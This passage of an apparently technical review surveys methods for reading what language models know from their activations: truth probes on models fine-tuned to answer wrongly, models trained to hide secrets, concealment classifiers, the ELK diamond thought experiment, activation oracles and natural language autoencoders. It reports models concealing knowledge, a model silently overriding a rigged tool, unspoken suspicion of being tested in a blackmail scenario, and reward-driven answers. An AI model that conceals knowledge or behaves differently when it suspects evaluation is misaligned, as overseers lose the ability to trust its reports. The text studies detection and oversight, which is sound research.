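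In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. In Bob's prompts, where they differ, probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output.

The choice of layer therefore matters, but an overseer can't make it by checking scores on Bob's hard questions, because that would require the answers. Mallen and colleagues propose using only Alice's easy questions and choosing the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above guessing as the best layer's. If the highest AUROC is 0.90, which is 0.40 above guessing, they choose the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88. They devised this rule partly because middle layers transferred better in these same models, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works.

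### Performance gap recovered

To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour it closes:

performance gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor measures how well Bob's answers match the truth on the hard questions. It is the AUROC, against the correct labels, of a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained with correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. Using this ceiling instead of 1 partly accounts for answers that the model doesn't know.

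On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, so it recovered (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53), or about 0.76 of the gap. The published figure is 0.75, and the small difference comes from rounding. The averages for several methods were:

| Method | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 |
| Difference of means | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 |
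| Contrast-consistent search | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 |
| Top principal component, trained on all examples | 0.36 |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all examples | 0.15 |

This is good evidence that a probe can track correct answers that the model does not output. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 0.89 of the gap. Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, nearly the same as the ceiling for Alice (0.867). So the information was still in the activations, and the other probes fell short mainly because they did not transfer perfectly.

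Contrast-consistent search, which looks for opposite scores within contrast pairs, had less encouraging results. Since it needs no labels, an overseer could train it directly on the hard questions, including Bob's. But doing so reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 0.54 to 0.15, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". This may be because Bob's answers also take opposite values within each pair, so the method could find them instead of the truth. The method was also sensitive to wording. When they varied the prompt templates for Mistral 7B, the method's score fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while that of logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

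The one advantage of contrast-consistent search was that its AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted its AUROC on Bob's hard ones well. A probe trained with labels could do very well on the easy questions and then reproduce Bob's answers on the hard ones.

Scores for single datasets can mislead. On capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, because the models had trouble learning Bob's errors. The best method scored −1.03, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, so the probe was still fairly accurate, but less so than Bob's supposedly untruthful answers. On a dataset about who wrote which books, the floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, and contrast-consistent search scored −14.59. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs across datasets before computing the ratio, so that such cases don't dominate.

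The measure can also overstate a probe's performance. On the squaring dataset, the floor was an AUROC of 0.26 and the ceiling 0.82, so a probe that guessed at random would recover (0.50 − 0.26)/(0.82 − 0.26), or 43% of the gap. The best method's score of 0.75 there corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.68.

Mallen and colleagues also compared their probes with ten million random ones, using Alice's easy questions to choose each random probe's sign. Random directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common, so a moderate AUROC on one dataset is weak evidence that training found anything.

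### A shortcut in the names

An overseer may only want to know when a model's answer is suspect. Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes could flag such answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose outputs were unusually far from that pattern. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, using no examples from Bob.

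Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing, because every normal prompt contained it. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested detectors on names absent from the detectors' training data. With these changes, detection on Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition and was often much worse on other datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best detectors were perfect on arithmetic but had an AUROC of only 0.58 on the populations of cities and 0.74 on the sentiment of reviews, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names in both cases.

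The names don't give away the correct answers, so this shortcut doesn't explain the success of the truth probes. In the same paper's version of a science dataset, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". If the original dataset was similarly unbalanced, the truth probes had almost no false examples to learn from, which could explain why the best method recovered only 0.40 of the gap on that dataset.

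### Models trained to keep a secret

A quirky model gives wrong answers, but a model can also hide what it knows by refusing to answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

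A second, smaller language model then had to guess the secret. In some trials it received words or descriptions extracted from the first model's activations. One extraction technique, for example, converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. On ordinary prompts, these words and descriptions usually improved the guesses, while those extracted in the same way from the model before fine-tuning mostly did not. The secret-keeping model's activations therefore contained information that fine-tuning had added.

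Simple prompting tricks worked better than reading the activations. When researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, the smaller model identified the gender and the encoded instruction over 90% of the time. These tricks were less effective with the secret word. Reading activations worked less well when researchers asked about the secret directly, and Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret. In Chalmers's terms, the knowledge may then be dispositional rather than occurrent, stored in the weights but absent from the activations that a probe reads. A probe could correctly report that the secret is absent from the activations even though the model could use it a moment later.

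Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tried to detect concealment without knowing what a model was hiding. They trained classifiers on short stories written by honest models and by models concealing knowledge of a topic unrelated to the stories, such as athletes or wars. The classifiers read only the text, so they had less information than a probe.

The results depended on how the researchers made the model conceal its knowledge. When they used fine-tuning, the classifiers were over 95% accurate, even on models and topics absent from the classifiers' training data. When they only instructed the model in its prompt, accuracy was at most 73%, even for classifiers trained on that model's own stories, and most classifiers failed on new models and topics. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, concealment by prompt became harder to detect as the models got larger,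 while concealment by fine-tuning stayed easy to detect at every size.

The classifiers were no better than guessing at detecting concealment by prompt in Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They gave the same label to every story, so it is unclear whether the stories contained no sign of concealment or the classifiers' training had failed. Using a larger classifier made no difference. A probe might still succeed, because the model has to process the instruction to conceal, and the probe could detect that processing in the activations.

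The classifiers that succeeded on fine-tuned models may have detected damage from the fine-tuning instead of concealment. Ashok and colleagues found that these models wrote less fluently, averaging 228 distinct three-word sequences per text, compared with 314 for the models that had only a prompt.

### The MechELK results

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, report higher accuracy on quirky models than earlier methods:

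| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| MechELK | 83.1% | 87.4% |

MechELK has three steps:

1. Add each possible answer to the question and find features of the activations that are more active with the correct answer than with the wrong ones.
2. Keep the features that make the model more likely to give the correct answer when added to its activations.
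3. Add those features to the activations and record the model's answer.

The first two steps take the correct answer as an input, which undermines the whole result. Suppose a model has not learned the capital of Mali. A prompt that ends in "Bamako" will activate features connected with that word, and adding these features will make the model more likely to answer "Bamako". MechELK would count this as hidden knowledge. If a researcher mistakenly entered "Lagos" as the correct answer, the same steps could produce "Lagos". An overseer also couldn't use the method on a question whose answer nobody knows.

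Park and colleagues also make reporting errors. Their text gives average accuracies across all the benchmarks of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for contrast-consistent search, but the results in their table average 83.4% and 74.0%. They also credit contrast-consistent search to Mallen and colleagues, although Burns and colleagues introduced it. The paper's results therefore provide no usable evidence that a probe or any similar method can find what a quirky model knows.

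### What fine-tuning builds

The main objection to planted models is that fine-tuning may make the truth unusually easy to read. Much of a quirky model's fine-tuning trains it to give correct answers to the same kind of question that researchers later ask. A model that learned to misreport because people rewarded its mistakes would not have had this training.

Bob's errors can also depend on the correct answer. In five of the 12 datasets, Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. To recognise it, a model presumably has to compute the true sum first, so the correct answer would be in its activations even when Bob is in the prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best method recovered between 0.86 and 0.92 of the gap on hemispheres, inference and sentiment, where Bob's rule doesn't depend on the correct answer.

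A quirky model also has only two characters to represent. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Bob's answers and tested them on Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to tracking the model's output. The models therefore seem to represent both characters' answers whichever name is in the prompt, and to select one later. Mallen and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, because an ordinary language model can imitate many people and in most contexts is unlikely to represent what any one of them, such as Jennifer Aniston, knows.

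They also tested whether the results depended on how lightly they had modified the models. Their main experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the share of the gap recovered fell from 0.76 to 0.69 for logistic regression on contrast pairs and from 0.68 to 0.57 for the difference of means, but rose slightly for contrast-consistent search, from 0.53 to 0.58. The methods therefore remained mostly successful under heavier modification, at least when it used the same narrow data.

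Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide the most direct evidence for the objection. Before and after fine-tuning, they ran each model on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models tested, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only question the models.

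Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, because every example in a narrow dataset shares the same theme. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, although one model then learned the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem with an early version of their secret-word models, which they had trained without unrelated conversations. Techniques that read activations were "unrealistically effective" on these models, so the team retrained them with ten times as much unrelated data as secret-keeping data.

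Quirky models were fine-tuned without such unrelated data. But Minder and colleagues needed the original model for comparison, and they recovered the subject of the training, not the answers to particular questions. Their findings are a good reason to distrust easy successes on planted models, but they don't show that truth probes exploit these traces.

Fine-tuning can also change what a model believes, and then the researchers' labels no longer describe its knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F. The model often applied the claim in other tasks and defended it when challenged, and linear probes largely failed to distinguish it from genuine knowledge. The probes could still distinguish trained-in claims that contradict basic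 facts, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and false claims that were only asserted in the prompt.

A probe that returns "Yes" to the claim about cakes is unsound, but it may still report the model's belief correctly. Tests on quirky models assume that the model still knows the correct answer when it gives Bob's answer. After heavier training the model might no longer know it, and a probe that returned the false answer would then report the model's belief correctly.

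A natural test uses models that developers, for their own reasons, trained to misreport. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about politically sensitive topics in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. When researchers fine-tuned one of them to be honest about unrelated subjects, the share of known facts that it revealed over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. That training contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the model must already have known the facts.

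Linear probes trained on unrelated data distinguished the true answers from the false ones. They did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers for the smaller model, but worse for the larger one. This is the best evidence so far that success on planted models carries over to natural ones, but it has limits. Casademunt and colleagues chose the layer and the wording of the training prompts partly by their results on ten sensitive questions, separate from the 90 used in the final test. Each training pair used the same true reply and differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information. The probes may therefore detect that a model is in a state of giving false information rather than whether a particular statement is true. Simple prompts also got around the censorship easily, so the knowledge may have been nearly as easy to elicit as in a planted model.

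In all these tests, the model misreports on topics or in contexts that researchers have already identified. Mallen and colleagues point out a harder case, in which a model never relies on the truth to produce its answers, but its answers are wrong only where people can't check them. A probe trained on questions that people can check would have no examples that separate the truth from what people would believe. This is known as the human-simulator problem.

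## Reporters that answer questions about a model's internal state

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the human-simulator problem with a thought experiment about a diamond. It looked for a way to train a reporter to answer honestly even where people can't check its answers.

### The diamond and the predictor

In the thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate well. The system's main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of.

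Some sequences produce good footage but a bad outcome. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor can predict this footage correctly only by taking the tampering into account, so its internal state should contain the fact missing from the footage. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all.

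A reporter attached to the predictor uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, but the reporter has to answer correctly in cases they don't understand.

A reporter fits the definition of a knowledge algorithm better than a truth probe does, because it receives the question separately from the state. An overseer can hold the predictor's state fixed and ask where the diamond is, whether the camera works and whether the thief has left.

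### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which, to work out what the reporter might learn. Given the footage so far and the actions, the predictor computes probabilities for everything else, including the later footage. They assume that people reason with a different net, which has variables such as "where the diamond is".

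One reporter that training might produce is the direct translator, which computes each of the human variables from the predictor's variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are on the pedestal. Another is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the two would answer:

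| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No |
| The thief visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera still shows it | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, so both reporters fit the data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits better, because it copies the mistake.

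The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both.

Both reporters look sound for questions about the diamond on the states that occur in training. In the last row of the table, the human simulator answers "Yes" to a false statement, so it is unsound there. The direct translator remains sound beyond the training states as long as the predictor's inferences are right. If a trick also leads the predictor to a wrong conclusion, the translator repeats the error, because it reports the predictor's belief. The human simulator also makes none of the predictor's extra information explicit, because it gives an overseer only what a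 person could have concluded by watching the footage.

### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a training method as a game in which one player proposes a method and the other describes a plausible case where it fails. They reject a method after a single such case, because they want one that works however capable the model becomes. The counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

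One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who thinks of only three others notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws, would still fit the data. It would fail later, when the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human understands. If AI assistants help the operator, the reporter has to imitate someone with a better understanding, but the predictor may still learn some things more easily than people can, even with help.

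Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to specify how a few human concepts appear in the predictor. But the simulator may still be simpler if the predictor is large enough, because the translator can grow with the predictor and the simulator does not. For example, if the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator must specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for penalising computation time, since the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation.

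A third proposal is to penalise reporters for relying on things that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, after it has computed whether the diamond is stolen. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it is safe. A reporter that answers "Yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond either is safe or will seem safe can therefore answer at that point, before the translator can.

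Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for inconsistent answers across different inputs, an idea similar to contrast-consistent search. They object that a bad reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent. In a milder test, probes trained on easy questions also worked on hard ones in quirky models, but researchers had planted the errors in those models and had also trained them on the truth.

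### Language models trained to read activations

Researchers have since built reporters out of language models. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. To create training data, they gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model to answer questions about the instruction from those activations. With a different instruction, the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" and the right answer "Formal and professional".

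Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such systems on a broader mixture of about a million examples, using three tasks:

- questions about a model's instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" or "Is this statement true?";
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives.

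The third task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much data for it as they like. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took the equivalent of only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the system adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, after rescaling it to the same length:

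h → h + |h| v/|v|.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and rescaling v = (0, 2) to that length before adding it gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Using (0, 200) for v would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) represents an oracle as a probability O(y | q, H) for each possible text y, given a question q and activations H. To serve as a knowledge algorithm, the oracle needs a rule that turns these probabilities into "Yes", "No" or "?". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows one way to get a usable score, which is to ask the oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compare its scores for the words "evaluation" and "deployment". The researchers also asked the question with the two words swapped and averaged the results,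 because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. Two cut-offs would turn this average into the three answers, as with a probe.

We can ask an oracle explicitly what a model believes, which we can't do with a truth probe. But the training data determine what the oracle's answers track, and none of Karvonen and colleagues' three tasks has labels for what a model believes about the world when the model is wrong. An oracle trained on human labels to answer "Is this statement true?" might therefore treat "Does the model believe this?" as the same question.

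Some newer training data rely less on human judgement. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe by Choi and colleagues in which the oracle reads every layer of the other model instead of one. In a quarter of the training examples, the oracle has to predict the other model's reply or the next step of that model's reasoning. The right answer in these examples is what the other model does, whether or not a person would agree with it.

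### What the oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations, and recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, they matched or beat the best prompting methods. An oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods needed a pipeline tuned for each task.

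The oracles also read differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. For models trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports, they scored about 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying the subject of the training. An existing method designed for such differences scored about the same but required tuning for each model.

These results show that oracles can extract information absent from the prompt, but not that an overseer can trust a single answer. The oracles were wrong about the secret word 79% of the time and rarely declined to answer, since nobody had trained them to express uncertainty. There were 20 possible words, so if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 19, an answer of "gold" would raise the chance that the secret word is "gold" from 5% to 21%.

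### Whose knowledge does the answer express?

A verbalizer is any language model that puts another model's activations into words. It also has knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether its answers draw on anything that an overseer couldn't get from the prompt. They began with a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Besides running two verbalizers, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without any activations:

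| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbalizer (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer did better on average than the model that had only the text, so high accuracy on this benchmark isn't evidence that a verbalizer can access the knowledge of the model whose activations it reads. But a verbalizer never sees the text, so it still has to extract at least the name of the country from the activations before it can supply the currency.

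Li and colleagues then tested whether extracting the text would be enough to answer the questions. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations (text inversion), then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. When the reconstruction used all the activations at one layer, average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge. This strategy resembles the human simulator, which also answers from what an overseer can already see.

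To separate the two models' knowledge, they fine-tuned the target, the model whose activations the verbalizer reads, on biographies of invented people. The verbalizer had never seen these biographies. In one version of the data, the people's tastes fitted the national or social background that their names suggested. In another, Li and colleagues shuffled the tastes among the people, and in the last they made up both the names and the tastes. The verbalizer trained on LatentQA had these accuracies with Llama:

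| Version | Favourite music | Favourite sport | Favourite board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes that fit the name | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tastes | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Invented names and tastes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when the target had learned the shuffled tastes, the verbalizer's answers matched the original tastes better. Shuffling should have made little difference if the answers came from what the target had learned, so they were apparently guesses based on the names.

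The zeros in the last row could also mean that the activations didn't contain the information. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe on an expanded set of invented people, with up to ten possible answers per question. The probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The verbalizers still scored zero, even one that had been trained on biographies of this kind. So the activations contained some of the information, but the verbalizers didn't output it. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it chose from a short list of answers, while the verbalizers had to produce the right word without a list.

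This criticism bears on soundness because a sound "Yes" establishes what the target model knows only if the overseer has no other source of information, and the verbalizer's own weights are another source. When the verbalizer correctly answers "the dollar", the target may have had no information beyond the words "United States". The overseer may have good grounds for accepting the answer, but it isn't evidence of what the target knows.

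### Replies and further sources of error

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, using shuffled tastes and the prompt "My name is" followed by a name. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, although the amount of training made little difference. Since the tastes were shuffled, guessing from the name can't easily explain the improvement. The results on secret-keeping models also suggest that the verbalizer does more than recover the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain the secret.

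They also attribute part of the failure to the target models, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The models may therefore not have learned the facts robustly. A model that reads only "My name is Maria Silva" also doesn't need to retrieve her favourite food, and an oracle can't read what the model hasn't retrieved. This defence is fair, but it also limits what an overseer can conclude when an oracle finds nothing.

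*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* similarly distinguishes between whether an activation represents a concept and whether the oracle can put that concept into words. According to its subtitle, fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts. An oracle that never mentions deception may therefore be unable to report it, even when the activation represents it.

There is also evidence that much of verbalizers' success comes from recovering the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) explicitly trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to reconstruct the gist and details of a text from the activations of larger models. It outperformed verbalizers built from those larger models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) likewise uses one small decoder to read several models. Some studies report that models explain their own activations better than other models do,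 and call this "privileged access". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) attribute this advantage to the design, since a copy of a model already works with activations in the same format, and do not regard it as evidence of introspection.

Vague answers are another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a remedy from other work, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This lets the oracle return "?", but it catches only errors that vary between samples. A verbalizer that guesses Maria Silva's favourite food from her name may give the same wrong answer every time.

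### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Activation oracles depend partly on training questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that largely avoids this dependence. A verbalizer turns an activation h into an English description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. The two are trained together, and training rewards descriptions that make the squared distance |h − ĥ|² small.

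They measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the activations' variance. If the variance is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the share is 0.7. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require readable English, so they first trained both parts on text summaries written by another language model. That step alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4.

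Such a system takes no question, so it isn't a knowledge algorithm by itself. A person or another model has to read the description and decide whether it supports a statement. The system can still reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this.

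The descriptions also included suspicions that the model didn't write down. In a simulated scenario that tested whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning didn't mention that this might be a test, but a description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario". Because nobody can check this directly against the model's belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the frequency of such descriptions changed as expected. They appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

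*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) directly tests text inversion. It applied verbalizers, without further training, to models that conceal a secret word. Three models with the same base had different secret words but received the same user message. At positions where the text was identical, the verbalizers named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time. Even perfectly reconstructing the text would not distinguish these models, so the verbalizers must have used information that fine-tuning had added to the activations.

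However, the descriptions often contain false claims, and further training does not reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure the error rate only for claims about the text, because they could check those. The error rate for claims about what the model is thinking could be quite different.

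*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it falsely. For example, suppose the verbalizer always wrote "the model is worried" for one kind of legal question, and the reconstructor learned to turn this phrase into the matching activation. Reconstruction would be excellent whether or not anything resembling worry was present.

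An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answers this objection. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then took descriptions that mentioned the reward, edited them to mention a penalty instead, and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. The words "reward" and "penalty" therefore had roughly their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor, and the model used the information they expressed. The experiment covers only one concept in a toy setting, so the kind of error that Šekrst and Geld describe could still occur with other concepts or in other settings.

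Anthropic has nevertheless used such descriptions in its safety work, including its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also investigates misconduct after the fact, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when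 it acted. Investigators can test a description by other means before acting on it, so a false one wastes some time. A monitor that had to stop a model by itself would need known error rates for the claims that are hardest to check.

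## Does the probe report this model's knowledge? Comparisons with its own answers and with other models

A verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge instead of the target model's. A linear probe has no such store of facts, but it is trained on labels written by people who knew the answers, so it may learn part of the answer from them. Its "Yes" would then reflect what it learned from the labels instead of the model's knowledge.

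Suppose a model's activations record each town's latitude, and researchers train a probe to detect whether the town's average January temperature is below freezing. The probe learns from the labels that northern towns tend to be cold, so it classifies new towns fairly well. But the model may never have connected latitude with temperature. An overseer who relies on this probe, like the one with a reference book, can know things that the model does not.

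In practice, it is hard to rule out that a probe has learned a pattern from its labels rather than reported what the model knows. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on activations and a few dozen labelled examples. These often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The paper concludes that language models know more than they say. But a probe may need only a few dozen labels to learn how a statistic varies with something else in the activations, such as a region's location. The paper also reports better estimates than the written answers without any labels for the statistic in question, by training on other data. This is better evidence for its conclusion, though the probe could learn much the same pattern from a related statistic.

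Comparing a probe with the model's own answers measures how much the probe adds to them. Comparing it with a probe on another model's activations tests whether the information is specific to the first model.

### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure what a model knows about a question by how well a scoring method ranks candidate answers:

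knowledge = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

This is close to an AUROC computed for a single question. The result depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external one, by more than chance would explain.

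One of their examples asks Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
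| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and the score is the fraction in which the correct answer ranks higher. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" is above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" is last, so the score is 3/8. When the model judges each answer, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", but a tie does not count as ranking higher. "Volvo" ranks above two, so the score is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

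But the probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones. An overseer could use the ranking only by assuming that one of the candidates is right. So perfect knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense can coexist with a knowledge algorithm that never returns "Yes" for a correct answer.

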